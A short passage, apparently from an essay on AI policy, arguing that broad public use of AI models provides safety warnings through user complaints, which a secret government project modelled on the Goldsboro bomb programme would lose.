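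General use also makes delay more harmful, since customers wait longer for a better product with every month of caution. But it helps safety in one way, because millions of people use AI models every day and complain publicly when something goes wrong. Nobody outside the weapons programme could do that for the bombs at Goldsboro. A government project that kept its best models at a secure site would lose these warnings.
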